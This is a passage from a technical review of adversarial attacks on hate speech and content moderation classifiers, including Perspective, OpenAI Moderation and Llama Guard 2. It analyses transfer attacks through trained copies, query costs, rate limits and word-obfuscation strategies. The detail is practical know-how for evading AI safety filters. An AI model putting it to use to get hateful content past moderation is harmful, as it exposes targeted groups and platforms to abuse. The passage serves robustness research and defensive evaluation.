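The order is the same in all four columns. It makes sense that tokenisation comes first, because it determines the model's features. The ranking is a good guide to which differences matter most, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the attack. With the genetic algorithm, none of the differences exceeds five points.

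Among news texts altered with PWWS, those prepared on word-based models with random embeddings fooled other such models 45.7% of the time but character-based models only 21.4% of the time. Using different pretrained embeddings made much less difference. For example, texts prepared on models with word2vec embeddings fooled other word2vec models 47.2% of the time and models with fastText embeddings 46.1% of the time.

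Transfer also depends on direction. Texts altered to fool LSTMs fooled the BERT family 19.0% of the time, while texts altered to fool the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. The formula allows for this because cos θ is the same in both directions but the length of the target's gradient is not. Yuan and colleagues offer a more concrete explanation. They replaced each word of a headline about storage, servers and the company HP with an "unknown" symbol and recorded how the models' confidence changed. Most models depended mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", so an attack on one changes words that the others also depend on. Models in the BERT family relied on more words, so replacing a few affected them less.

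All six open hate speech classifiers that Shen and colleagues tested use BERT or RoBERTa, as do the copies they trained. Both models split text into word fragments, so the classifiers differ little in tokenisation, the factor that hindered transfer most in the news and review experiments. Even within the BERT family, where tokenisation and architecture are similar, Yuan and colleagues measured an average transfer rate of 39.6% on news, so most of the altered texts did not fool the second model.

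### Shared training data

All 63 models learned from the same labelled texts, and Yuan and colleagues found that much of the transfer can be traced to those texts. They selected six varied models and recorded which word replacements changed the models' combined score the most. From these they made general rules of the form "if the label is positive, replace this word with that one". With up to 30% of the words changed, the rules fooled the 63 models on 69.0% of news items and 87.7% of reviews, without querying the model under attack. PWWS, which attacks each model directly, fooled them on 69.1% and 92.0%, using 176 and 98 queries per text respectively.

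They then made a second list without using any model, by counting how often each word occurs with each label in the training texts and looking for synonyms with different counts. In the film reviews, for example, "flaws" is associated with positive reviews and "flaw" with negative ones, a difference no reader would take as a sign of the reviewer's opinion. Changing the plural to the singular therefore pushes a model trained on these reviews towards "negative". Replacement rules of this kind fooled the models on 39.6% of news items and 79.0% of reviews.

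An attack can work on dozens of models because they all learned the same accidental patterns from one dataset. The BERT family was less affected, at 19.7% and 45.1%, perhaps because it had already learned from a lot of other text. The study didn't vary the training data, so it doesn't show how much transfer would remain between models trained on different data. Yuan and colleagues also repeated the procedure on a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The rules made using six selected models fooled three other models on 68.4% to 73.8% of examples, but those three also used the same dataset.

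Hate speech classifiers share training data to varying degrees. The two Detoxify models were both trained on the Wikipedia comments, and several open classifiers were trained on tweets. Perspective's and OpenAI's training data are not public. The copies in *HateBench* were trained on machine-written texts, so shared training texts probably don't explain why attacks on them transfer to the targets. However, the targets' answers pass on to the copies some of the word associations that the targets learned from their own data.

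### Identity terms and insults

Shen and colleagues studied which words most affect the scores of Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service and TweetHate. They took 1,000 texts from their collection, replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the score. They combined this with the largest change they could cause by swapping the word for one of its possible replacements, and ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times. They list the 15 most influential words for each classifier.

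Seven words appear on all three lists. Four of them name identity groups, and the other three are "weak", "lack" and "confused". Any two of the lists share eight or nine words. If replacing a shared word lowers the score on a substitute classifier, it therefore has a fair chance of lowering the score on another classifier too. Replacing a word that the lists don't share is less likely to work on both.

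Part of the overlap comes from the texts, which language models wrote in response to prompts about 34 identity groups, so words about those groups would be frequent and prominent for any classifier. The lists also show that a word matters to each classifier, but not that it matters equally. In the three-word example, all three words mattered to both models, but the first attack still failed.

Shen and colleagues compared texts before and after an attack and found that the attack tends to replace negative words and words for identity groups with words that contribute less to the score. The original words are also what make a text hateful towards a particular group, so the alterations most likely to transfer are among the most likely to destroy the meaning.

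### Different definitions of hate

Two classifiers can depend on the same words and still define hate speech differently. Suppose one counts only threats and incitement, as one of the tweet collections does, while the other also counts insults. Both will flag a text that insults and threatens a group. An attacker altering the text to fool the narrower classifier can stop once the threat is gone, but the broader one will still flag the insult. To fool the broader classifier, the attacker has to remove both, so the altered text will probably fool the narrower one too, though it may contain little hate by then.

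*HateBench* can't show how large this effect is, because Shen and colleagues chose only classifiers whose definitions of hate speech were in line with their own. They kept four of the seven most downloaded classifiers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and added four well-known ones. An attacker who downloads a classifier without checking its definition may end up with a much worse match to the target. Restricting a test to eligible texts doesn't remove the problem, because the text that insults and threatens is eligible for both classifiers.

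## How often do altered texts transfer between hate speech classifiers?

In the best-documented experiments, altered texts transfer about a third of the time. Shen and colleagues altered hateful texts to get past copies of three classifiers, and between 20.8% and 49.6% of them also got past the original. Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment on three sets of texts and got rates from 18.5% to 59.7%. Two other recent studies, one of a large language model that moderates text and one of models that moderate images, report rates from under 1% to 42%. This range is wide partly because the rates measure different things.

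### Attacks prepared on copies

Both teams attacked their BERT and RoBERTa copies with TextFooler, which replaces the words that most affect the copy's score with words of similar meaning until the copy's label changes. In this version of the experiment, the attacker uses the copy's scores but not its gradients.

The first two columns of rates come from the original study and the last three from the reproduction. For the Moderation rows, the original study attacked OpenAI's text-moderation model and the reproduction attacked its successor, omni-moderation.

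| Substitute | Target | Source success, Shen and colleagues | Target success, Shen and colleagues | Target success, same texts | Target success, resampled texts | Target success, newly generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Perspective | 99.2% | 47.1% | 40.3% | 43.3% | 32.5% |
| RoBERTa | Moderation | 95.6% | 32.7% | 27.4% | 29.7% | 40.2% |
| RoBERTa | TweetHate | 96.6% | 49.6% | 59.7% | 52.1% | 43.7% |
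| BERT | Perspective | 100% | 37.8% | 42.0% | 34.2% | 35.0% |
| BERT | Moderation | 100% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 24.6% | 32.1% |
| BERT | TweetHate | 98.3% | 20.8% | 20.2% | 21.0% | 18.5% |

The attack almost always succeeded against the copy, with success rates of 95.6% to 100% in the original study and 90.0% to 100% in the reproduction. An operator can therefore learn little from these rates about which targets are at risk. For example, every altered text got past the BERT copy of Moderation, but only a quarter got past Moderation itself.

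The target success rate, averaged over the six pairs, was 35.6% in the original study and 35.3%, 34.2% and 33.7% in the reproduction's three samples. These averages are close partly by chance, because the Moderation rows changed target and rose on the new texts while most of the others fell. Without those rows, the averages are 38.8%, 40.6%, 37.7% and 32.4%. Becker and colleagues conclude that biased sampling had slightly inflated the original results, but they base this mainly on direct attacks, which succeeded 6.2 percentage points less often on the fresh sample. The success rate of attacks through a copy changed by only about one point on that sample.

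Individual pairs were much less stable. On the same texts, the rate for the RoBERTa copy of TweetHate rose from 49.6% to 59.7%, and the rate for the RoBERTa copy of Perspective fell from 47.1% to 40.3%. Google may have changed Perspective between the two studies, but Becker and colleagues could not tell. TweetHate, however, is a model anyone can download, and TextFooler's direct attack on it succeeded 97.5% of the time in both studies, so the ten-point change in its rate probably comes from the copy. Random choices in training can cause such differences, as they did among Jagielski and colleagues' copies. Each rate in the table seems to come from a single copy. An attacker who ends up with a poor copy can train another on the same outputs without sending the target more training queries.

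The samples are also small, at about 120 texts per pair. A measured rate of 47.1% is compatible with a true rate of 38% to 56%, and a measured rate of 20.8% with a true rate of 15% to 29%. These ranges only cover uncertainty from the choice of texts, and training the copy adds more.

### Which texts these rates describe

Shen and colleagues drew their 120 texts at random from machine-written hate speech that all three targets had flagged, which excludes hate speech that any of the three had missed. The rates therefore describe texts that are relatively easy to detect and fairly long. The median text in the collection has 50 words, and the attacks changed 12.2% to 20.5% of the words, or six to ten words in a text of that length. A short post may not have that many words to replace, and neither team tried the attack on posts written by people.

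The percentages aren't all out of 120 texts. No whole number of texts out of 120 gives 47.1%, but 56 out of 119 does. The two rates for the RoBERTa copy of Moderation fit a total of 113 texts, of which 108 fooled the copy and 37 fooled Moderation. Becker and colleagues found that Moderation had passed six of the 120 texts before anyone altered them. The calculation probably excluded texts that one of the models passed before alteration, which is correct because the alteration didn't cause those passes.

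Those six texts were in the sample because of a mismatch between thresholds. Shen and colleagues selected texts that Moderation scored at 0.055 or higher, but they counted an altered text as a success once its score dropped below 0.37. A text that started at 0.40 needed only a small drop in score. The mismatch should have made Moderation look more vulnerable than it was, yet both copies did worse against it than against Perspective.

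The experiment applied a threshold of 0.356 to Perspective's identity attack score rather than its main toxicity score. A platform with a threshold of 0.7 on the same score would have passed every altered text that succeeded in the experiment, and probably some that failed. It would also have passed more of the originals, making them ineligible, so an operator can't apply the 47.1% to a different threshold.

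The attacked texts also came from the collection used to train the copies. About 80% of the collection's hateful texts went into training, so unless the researchers kept the 120 attacked texts apart, each copy had been trained on the target's classification of most of them. An attacker who wants to post something new wouldn't have that classification without first submitting the unaltered text. The experiment doesn't show whether any such training helped the attack.

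For most pairs, nearly all attacked texts fooled the copy, so the transfer rate is similar whether it is calculated over all attacked texts or only those that fooled the copy. The difference is larger in the resampled set, where the RoBERTa copy of TweetHate had a source success rate of 91.2% and a target success rate of 52.1%. If both rates have the same denominator, between about 47% and 57% of the texts that fooled the copy also fooled TweetHate, depending on how many of the texts that failed on the copy still fooled TweetHate.

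### RoBERTa copies do better against a RoBERTa model

Against TweetHate, the RoBERTa copies reached 43.7% to 59.7%, while the BERT copies reached 18.5% to 21.0%. The gap was at least 25 percentage points in every sample, far more than sampling error would produce.

RoBERTa led by only five to eight points against OpenAI's models. Against Perspective, it led by about nine points in two of the samples and was slightly behind in the other two.

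The obvious explanation is that TweetHate is also a RoBERTa model. (*HateBench* gives no architecture for Perspective or Moderation.) Two RoBERTa models start from similar pretraining and split words into the same fragments, so when the attacker swaps in a synonym, both receive the same fragments and have learned similar associations for them. This agrees with the experiments on news and reviews, where transfer dropped most when the two models split text differently.

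There are other possible explanations, but the data count against each of them to some extent:

- RoBERTa might simply make a better substitute for any target. It would then have a consistent lead against Perspective too.
- The RoBERTa copy might imitate TweetHate more faithfully. It did agree with TweetHate slightly more often in the original study. But for copies trained on the newer collection, the difference was only one point (93.8% to 92.8%), and RoBERTa still led by 25 points in target success.
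- Attacks on the RoBERTa copy might change more words, which would give them a better chance against any model. That was true in three of the four samples. On the newly generated texts, the attack on the BERT copy changed more words (17.7% against 16.4%) and still did much worse.

A shared model family remains the most plausible explanation, but the evidence for it comes from a single target. Anything else peculiar to TweetHate, such as its 13 collections of training tweets, would affect the same rows of the table. Copying a classifier built on BERT would separate the two explanations. If the family matters, the BERT copy should do better than the RoBERTa copy. Shen and colleagues evaluated eight classifiers, three of which use BERT, but they didn't attack any of those three.

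Perspective may belong to neither family. Becker and colleagues cite *A New Generation of Perspective API* for the service. In that paper, Lees, Tran and colleagues (2022) describe building it on models that process text as characters. That would explain why neither copy has a lasting advantage against it. It would also mean that a large difference in how models split text doesn't prevent transfer, because 32.5% to 47.1% of the altered texts got past Perspective.

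An operator who tests with only one substitute can badly underestimate the risk. Someone who tested TweetHate with a BERT copy would have concluded that about one altered text in five gets through. With a RoBERTa copy, which requires no more queries from the attacker, about one in two gets through. Anyone who builds a classifier on a public base model should include that model among the substitutes.

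### OpenAI's older and newer moderation models

Omni-moderation passed 27.4% of the original texts prepared on the RoBERTa copy and 22.1% of those prepared on the BERT copy. The older text-moderation model passed 32.7% and 25.4%, respectively. Becker and colleagues interpret omni-moderation's lower rates as an improvement in robustness, and the results of their direct attacks mostly support this interpretation.

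The transfer results alone are weak evidence for this. The drops are 5.3 and 3.3 points, both within sampling error. The rate for the RoBERTa copy of TweetHate changed by ten points between the same two studies, even though its target stayed the same. The older model also had the mismatched threshold described above, which made it easier to move the scores of some of its texts across the threshold.

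Omni-moderation, however, passed 40.2% and 32.1% of the newly generated texts, more than its predecessor had passed of the old ones. Becker and colleagues suggest that OpenAI made the model more robust on texts like those in the original collection, and that the gain doesn't extend to hate speech from other language models. Labelling errors are another possible cause. A language model, GPT-5-mini, decided which of the new texts were hateful, and when the researchers checked a sample by hand, about a fifth of the texts it had called hateful were not. Such texts may be easier to push below a threshold, but that should have raised the rates for the other targets as well, and those mostly fell. Since nobody attacked the older model with the new texts, it's unclear whether they are hard for omni-moderation in particular.

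Becker and colleagues used a version of omni-moderation dated September 2024, before *HateBench* came out in 2025, so any difference between the two models is probably not a response to the published attack. Later versions of the service could behave differently.

Perspective was still available during the reproduction, but it closes at the end of 2026. After that, researchers will be able to repeat these tests exactly only on classifiers they can store and run themselves, such as TweetHate.

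### Alterations that work without a substitute

An altered text can get past several classifiers even if its writer never used a substitute model. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) reported fooling Perspective soon after its release. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) studied how to evade hate speech detection in *All You Need is "Love"*. Shen and colleagues cite both papers among those that found that misspelling words or avoiding certain phrases can be enough to evade detection.

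TextBugger, an attack by Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), makes such changes more selectively. It finds the sentences and words that contribute most to a classifier's answer and replaces those words with typos or synonyms. Shen and colleagues ran TextBugger only as a direct attack and used TextFooler for all their transfer tests, so their transfer rates cover replaced words but not misspelled ones.

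Every rate in the table above may include some texts that got past the target simply because the attack had changed many words, whichever model had guided it. In earlier work on photographs, Liu and colleagues checked for this by adding random noise, which sometimes fooled another network too. The equivalent for text would be to replace the same number of words with randomly chosen synonyms and send the result to the target. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues report such a test.

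The results against TweetHate partly substitute for a test with random synonyms. The same attack was run on the same texts with the BERT and RoBERTa copies, and it changed a similar share of words, at least in the two newer samples. If only the amount of change mattered, both copies should have had about the same success. Changes guided by the BERT copy got 18.5% to 21.0% of the texts past TweetHate, so changing words as such probably explains the RoBERTa copy's success on at most about that share of texts. The rest must depend on which words were chosen using the RoBERTa copy. The results don't rule out that random synonyms would have worked as well as the changes guided by the BERT copy.

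### From small classifiers to Llama Guard 2

The targets discussed so far are specialised classifiers or services whose design is secret. Moderation increasingly relies on large language models. One is Meta's Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters, over 60 times as many as BERT or RoBERTa. Given a text, it generates the word "safe" or "unsafe".

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tested whether texts altered to fool small classifiers also fool Llama Guard 2. They trained four source classifiers, one BERT and one RoBERTa on each of two datasets. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, while ToxiGen contains statements that the language model GPT-3 generated about 13 minority groups. They trained the classifiers on the datasets' own labels, without using Llama Guard 2's answers, so this test is harder for the attacker than the tests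 with copies.

Unlike the attacks in the table above, this attack used the source classifier's gradients. It was run on 7,400 texts for each source classifier, and the successfully altered texts were then passed to Llama Guard 2. An altered text counted as a transfer if Llama Guard 2 had classified the original correctly but misclassified the altered version.

| Source classifier | Texts that fooled the source | Transfer, all texts | Transfer, toxic texts only |
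|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on Jigsaw | 5,026 | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on Jigsaw | 2,415 | 1.8% | 18.9% |
| BERT, trained on ToxiGen | 5,116 | 14.6% | 42.2% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ToxiGen | 4,496 | 8.3% | 30.8% |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe transfer to Llama Guard 2 as negligible, based on rates that combine toxic and harmless texts. The attack succeeded if it made the source classifier either miss a toxic text or flag a harmless one. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw texts were toxic, so at least 88% of the 5,026 that fooled the BERT classifier must have been harmless. The 3.1% rate therefore mostly measures how often altering a harmless text made Llama Guard 2 flag it, which has little to do with evasion.

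Llama Guard 2 classified only about 6.5% of the toxic Jigsaw texts as unsafe before any alteration, because its list of forbidden categories doesn't include comments that are merely rude or offensive. An attack could therefore change the answer from right to wrong on only about 38 of the 583 texts. The reported transfer rates of 26.3% and 18.9% can't be shares of all the toxic texts, since both exceed 6.5%, but they would fit 10 texts out of 38 and 7 out of 37. With so few texts, a measured rate of 26.3% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 42%.

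The low overall figure for Jigsaw therefore doesn't mean that Llama Guard 2 resists attacks on such comments. It missed about 545 of the 583 toxic texts before they were altered, and if it missed 10 more afterward, the total would be about 555. Its accuracy on the whole Jigsaw set was 90.5%, lower than the 92.1% a program would get by calling every text safe.

ToxiGen is a fairer test because about half of its texts are toxic and Llama Guard 2 has a category for hate. The transfer rate for toxic texts was 42.2% for those prepared on BERT and 30.8% for those prepared on RoBERTa. These rates are in the same range as those for copies of Perspective, even though the source models had no access to the target's outputs and the target was a much larger model of a different type.

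The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, however, because the ToxiGen rates leave out texts that failed to fool the source, while the first table's rates include them. The attack fooled the BERT source on 69.1% of the ToxiGen texts. If it did equally well on toxic and harmless texts, 42.2% of the successes would be about 29% of all the toxic texts attacked. Llama Guard 2 was also only about 69% accurate on ToxiGen, so it was probably unsure about many of the texts it got right. Small changes of any kind might change its verdict on those texts, and again there is no comparison with random changes.

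Furniturewala and Zubiaga also conclude that transfer depends on the dataset and not on the architecture. The dataset clearly matters, but texts prepared on BERT transferred more often than texts prepared on RoBERTa in all four comparisons. This doesn't necessarily mean that BERT is the better source, because the attack used a BERT language model to suggest replacement words for both classifiers, and the two were fooled by different sets of texts. Still, the results show that RoBERTa's advantage against TweetHate isn't general, which is what one would expect if the advantage came from a shared model family.

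### Images that cause false alarms

The lowest transfer rates come from models that moderate images together with text. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless photographs so that such a model would reject them as unsafe. The attacker wants to disrupt a service by making it turn away ordinary requests, the opposite of evasion.

The test covered four models, Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. It used 100 everyday photographs from each of two public collections, with every pixel changed by at most 16 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The models received each altered photograph along with typical user requests, such as a question about the picture. The model that the attack was designed for wrongly rejected 75.6% to 85.9% of these requests, while the other three rejected between 0.7% and 3.7%. Photographs altered for Llama Guard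 3 Vision, for instance, caused false alarms 0.9% of the time on LLaVA-Guard and 3.7% on Qwen-Guard.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into a list of numbers. Their attack alters the photograph so that these numbers resemble those of violent or sexual images. Each of the four models has a different encoder, so a pixel pattern that produces such numbers in one may not do so in another. By contrast, a synonym that lowers one classifier's hate score may well lower the scores of others, because they all learned from the way people use the word.

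These low rates don't rule out image attacks that transfer between moderation models. Shi and colleagues didn't try to make their attacks transfer. They assume the attacker may be a competitor that has its own moderation model and would prefer the images to harm only the other service. Liu and colleagues got much higher rates by altering photographs to fool several networks at once. Shi and colleagues report no such attempt, so their 3.7% rate is for an attack tailored to a single encoder.

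## Why do white-box and black-box success rates differ?

White-box and black-box success rates can differ by 2 percentage points or by 50, depending on what extra access the attacker gets. This may be full knowledge of the target, the ability to test texts on the target and see its scores, or the gradients of a substitute model. Studies of hate speech classifiers have measured how much each kind of access helps, and all three comparisons tend to be called "white-box versus black-box".

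*HateVersarial* (Grolman, Binyamini and colleagues, 2022) measured how much full knowledge of the target helps an attacker when the target is a classifier of user accounts. Shen and colleagues tested the other two kinds of access on texts. The table gives their results for Perspective, with RoBERTa as the substitute model.

| What the attacker gains | Success without it | Success with it | Gap in points |
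|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the target (user accounts) | 75% | 88% | 13 |
| The target's scores for trial texts (Perspective) | 47.1% | 96.6% | 49.5 |
| The substitute's gradients (Perspective) | 47.1% | 48.7% | 1.6 |

The 47.1% appears twice because the same transfer attack is the baseline for both comparisons. Only the top row compares white-box and black-box attacks on the target. Shen and colleagues had no access to Perspective's internals, and they note that "white-box" in their transfer results refers to the substitute.

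### Full knowledge of the target

Grolman and colleagues attacked models that classify a user from a table of features. Their attack searches for the smallest number of influential features that must change to flip the model's classification. It considers only features the attacker can alter, such as how many accounts a user follows, and not fixed ones, such as the date the account was opened. The attack can make a hateful user look ordinary or an ordinary user look hateful, which could get a legitimate account closed. On a public dataset of hateful Twitter users, it succeeded 88% of the time with full knowledge of the model and 75% of the time with none.

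The 13-point gap between white-box and black-box success rates is a poor guide to attacks on text. This attack changed numbers in a table, which can be altered slightly, and the result doesn't have to still read as hateful to a person. That makes it more like the attack Demontis and colleagues ran on Android apps than like replacing words in a post. The two success rates also combine attacks that hide hateful users with attacks that make ordinary users look hateful.

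An attacker who knows nothing about a model has to guess which features matter, and the better the guess, the smaller the gap between white-box and black-box success rates. If the guess came from a substitute model trained on the same public dataset as the target, the 75% figure would overstate what an outsider without that data could do.

People can guess surprisingly well which words in a text to obfuscate. *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems* (2022) asked people which words in a post they would obfuscate, then applied 12 ways of obfuscating words to four datasets and tested several types of detection system. Obfuscating the words that people had picked did almost as much damage as a white-box attack, and much more than obfuscating words from a general dictionary.

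The word lists that Shen and colleagues compiled help explain this. Classifiers depend heavily on insults and the names of groups, and a person trying to hide a hateful post would obfuscate the same words. Knowing the target's parameters helps an attacker little if they could have guessed the most important words without them. An operator who tests a classifier by obfuscating words at random will therefore underestimate the risk from people who have no technical access.

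### Feedback from the target

Shen and colleagues ran five direct attacks on each of their three targets. All five are black-box, but the attacker can submit as many trial texts as needed and read the target's scores. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Direct attack | What it changes | Perspective | Moderation | TweetHate |
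|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Spelling | 78.2% (126) | 72.8% (100) | 75.8% (82) |
| TextBugger | Spelling and words | 84.9% (194) | 83.3% (137) | 78.3% (131) |
| PWWS | Words | 93.3% (504) | 90.3% (456) | 88.3% (457) |
| TextFooler | Words | 96.6% (329) | 97.4% (222) | 97.5% (207) |
| Paraphrase | The whole text | 82.4% (19) | 93.9% (11) | 83.3% (17) |

Both teams used TextFooler on the target directly and on their copies of it, so its results can be used to compare direct attacks with transfer. In all 24 comparisons, across the original study and the three samples of the reproduction, TextFooler's success rate was 38 to 79 points higher when it queried the target directly than when it worked through a copy.

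TextFooler uses the target's scores in three ways. It first deletes each word in turn to find which ones matter most. Then it tries several synonyms for an important word and keeps one that lowers the score. It repeats this with further words until the target no longer flags the text. When the attack runs on a copy, the copy's scores guide these decisions, so the attacker may pick a word that matters less to the target, choose a synonym that doesn't lower the target's score, or stop too early. The attacker can discover these errors only after submitting the finished text to the target.

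The direct attack succeeded more often even though it changed less of the text. Against Perspective, it replaced 11.9% of the words, while the attack through the RoBERTa copy replaced 18.9% and succeeded half as often. The directly attacked texts also stayed closer in meaning to the originals (0.874 against 0.797 on a scale where 1 means identical). The direct attack changed fewer words for all six pairs of substitute and target. Feedback gives the direct attack an advantage by showing the attacker which changes work on that particular target.

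The paraphrase attack suggests that seeing only the target's yes-or-no decisions also helps an attacker a lot. The attack asks a language model to reword the whole text, so it doesn't need to know which words affect the target's decision. The average of 11 to 19 queries suggests that the attacker keeps submitting rewordings until one passes. If each rewording had a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others, at least one of 20 would pass 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). However, many of the successful paraphrases were no longer hateful, so the attack's success rates overstate the danger.

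Hiding a classifier's scores would make it harder for an attacker to rank words and choose synonyms, but it wouldn't stop them from retrying. Shen and colleagues didn't test their word-replacement attacks with labels only. Their 96.6% success rate applies to an attacker who can query Perspective directly and read its scores. Someone who posts on a platform usually learns only whether the post stays up, unless the platform uses a classifier that the public can also query elsewhere.

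### What feedback costs

TextFooler probably uses most of its 329 queries to try synonyms, since ranking the words takes one query per word, or about 50 for a text of median length. Shen and colleagues instead attribute most of the queries in a direct attack to ranking. A transfer attack requires about 5,800 queries to train the copy, then one query to the target per text.

The transfer attack also fails more often, so queries per successful attack are a fairer comparison. For Perspective, the direct attack needs 329 / 0.966, or about 341, queries per success. The attack through the RoBERTa copy needs 1 / 0.471, or about 2, plus the queries used to train the copy. For 100 successes, the direct attack needs about 34,000 queries and the transfer attack about 6,000, including training.

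Attacking through a small copy can take fewer queries than attacking directly, even counting the queries used to train the copy. The RoBERTa copy of TweetHate trained on 100 answers has a success rate of 23.3%, so the first success takes about 104 queries on average, including the 100 for training. This is half as many as the direct attack needs. The saving would be smaller on the fresh texts, where small copies were less successful.

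Shen and colleagues also report that attacking a copy is 13 to 21 times faster than attacking the classifier directly. This figure is for the RoBERTa copies of Perspective and Moderation, whose web services take time to answer. It compares the time per attempt and excludes the time needed to train the copy. Per successful attack, the copies were only about six times faster. TweetHate runs on the attacker's own computer, and attacking its RoBERTa copy was slower than attacking it directly, at 2.0 seconds per text compared with 1.75.

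A rate limit changes these figures a lot. Becker and colleagues used Perspective's free tier, which allowed one request per second, and their direct attack took 321 seconds per text instead of the original 38. Their attack through a RoBERTa copy took under 6 seconds, including the final query to Perspective. Per successful attack, using the copy was about 24 times faster. At one request per second, an attacker could collect 5,800 training answers in less than two hours. The limit therefore slows a direct attack on many texts far more than it slows training a copy.

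### Gradients of the substitute

An attacker who has built a copy can read its gradients as well as its scores, so both teams ran a version of TextFooler that uses the copy's gradients. The attacker still submits each finished text to the target once and can't see inside the target. The table gives the success rate against the target without gradients, then with them. As before, the reproduction used OpenAI's newer moderation model.

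| Substitute | Target | Shen and colleagues | Becker and colleagues, same texts | Resampled texts | Newly generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Perspective | 47.1% → 48.7% | 40.3% → 44.5% | 43.3% → 41.7% | 32.5% → 32.5% |
| RoBERTa | Moderation | 32.7% → 37.2% | 27.4% → 32.7% | 29.7% → 35.0% | 40.2% → 40.2% |
| RoBERTa | TweetHate | 49.6% → 51.3% | 59.7% → 63.9% | 52.1% → 52.1% | 43.7% → 40.3% |
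| BERT | Perspective | 37.8% → 38.7% | 42.0% → 42.0% | 34.2% → 40.8% | 35.0% → 41.7% |
| BERT | Moderation | 25.4% → 25.7% | 22.1% → 26.5% | 24.6% → 21.2% | 32.1% → 33.9% |
| BERT | TweetHate | 20.8% → 21.0% | 20.2% → 21.8% | 21.0% → 16.8% | 18.5% → 16.8% |

With gradients, all six success rates rose in the original study, by an average of 1.5 points. Shen and colleagues published only rounded rates, but the number of texts can be roughly estimated from them. For the RoBERTa copy of Perspective, 47.1% fits 56 texts out of 119 and 48.7% fits 58, so the attack succeeded on two more texts with gradients. By the same estimate, it succeeded on two more for the RoBERTa copy of TweetHate and five more for the RoBERTa copy of Moderation. For the BERT copies, the increase was one text for Perspective and none for the other two. The rates for the BERT copy of Moderation fit 29 texts out of 114 without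 gradients and 29 out of 113 with them, so that small rise may come entirely from the smaller total.

A difference of two texts is far too small to show that gradients help, since 48.7% is well within the 95% interval for 56 out of 119 (about 38% to 56%). Both versions of the attack used the same texts, so a better test would look at which texts changed from failure to success or the reverse. Even in the best case for gradients, where two texts changed to success and none changed to failure, a result this favourable would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

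In the reproduction, using gradients raised the attack success rate in 9 of the 18 comparisons, left it unchanged in 4 and lowered it in 5. The average gain was 1.4 percentage points. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing at least 9 rises among the 14 comparisons that changed. Most of the gain came from the texts that Shen and colleagues had used, where it averaged 3.3 points, compared with about half a point on each of the other two samples.

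For Perspective and TweetHate, the success rate with gradients was higher in 5 of 12 comparisons, the same in 3 and lower in 4, although Becker and colleagues describe both targets as consistently more vulnerable when the attacker uses gradients. For the RoBERTa copy of TweetHate, they measured a rate of 63.9% with gradients and 59.7% without them on the same texts, a difference of about four points, or five texts. They call the 63.9% significantly higher than a rate of 51.3% without gradients, but 51.3% is the original study's rate *with* gradients.

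### Why the gains are so small

The gradients seem to have saved the attacker work without making the attack much stronger. With them, the attack made fewer queries to the copy in all 24 comparisons across the two studies. In the reproduction, it made an average of 50 fewer per text, about one for each word in a typical text. That is what one would expect if the attack used gradients to estimate every word's importance at once, instead of deleting the words one at a time, and otherwise worked as before. However, the attacker can query the copy almost freely anyway, without alerting the target's operator.

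Using gradients didn't even make the attack more successful against the copies. The source success rate rose in 7 of the 24 comparisons, stayed the same in 7 and fell in 10. It had little room to rise because it was already at least 90% in every comparison. Also, deleting a word measures its actual effect on the copy's score, while a gradient only estimates that effect from a very small shift.

Shen and colleagues write that gradients also improved the quality of the altered texts, which became more fluent in all six pairs. But the texts also moved further from their original meaning in all six, and the attack changed more words in five. Changing more words could explain some of the small gains in the original study, but not all of those in the reproduction. There, the attack through the RoBERTa copy of Perspective changed fewer words in the original study's texts when it used gradients (16.6%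 instead of 18.0%) and still gained four points.

These experiments test one modest use of a substitute's gradients, in an attack that still stops once the substitute's label flips, so they don't show that gradients are useless for transfer. An attacker could also use gradients to keep lowering the substitute's score well below its threshold, which made a large difference when Liu and colleagues altered photographs.

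### Why a stronger attack on the substitute may not transfer better

Some words that change the copy's output also change the target's, but others change only the copy's. An attack that searches harder for the words that most affect the copy will find more of both kinds.

Suppose replacing word A would lower the copy's score by 0.32 and the target's by 0.30, while replacing word B would lower the copy's score by 0.35 but the target's by only 0.10. An attack that compares the two precisely on the copy chooses B. A cruder attack that happened to choose A would work better on the target. The more replacements an attacker can compare, the more likely it is that the top-ranked one ranks first because of an effect on the copy that the target doesn't share.

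Under simple assumptions, one can say how much of the apparent effect to expect on the target. Let c be the shared part of a replacement's effect and q the quirk, so that the copy's score falls by d = c + q. If c and q are independent and both follow a bell curve around zero, then for replacements with a given d the average shared part is

d · Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(q)).

If the shared effects and the quirks vary equally, a replacement that lowers the copy's score by 0.40 lowers the target's by 0.20 on average. More precise gradients don't improve this ratio, because they describe the quirks as accurately as the shared effects. Using a more faithful copy improves it, as does attacking several copies at once, since their quirks partly cancel out.

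An attack also counts as stronger if it flips the copy's label with fewer changes. If it stops at the first flip, a more efficient search can leave more of the words that the target relies on unchanged. The results with gradients don't show this clearly, because the number of replaced words and the success rates both changed only slightly.

### When a white-box attack on the target does worse

An attacker with full knowledge of the target can always ignore that knowledge and use a substitute model instead. The best possible white-box attack must therefore succeed at least as often as the best transfer attack, if both may make the same changes to the same texts. When a transfer attack does better in a study, the white-box attack has missed changes that would have fooled the target. It may have searched too little, or the gradients it followed may have contained little useful information.

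Many classifiers produce uninformative gradients when they are very confident. They first compute a raw value z that can be any number, then squeeze it into a score between 0 and 1 with

s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

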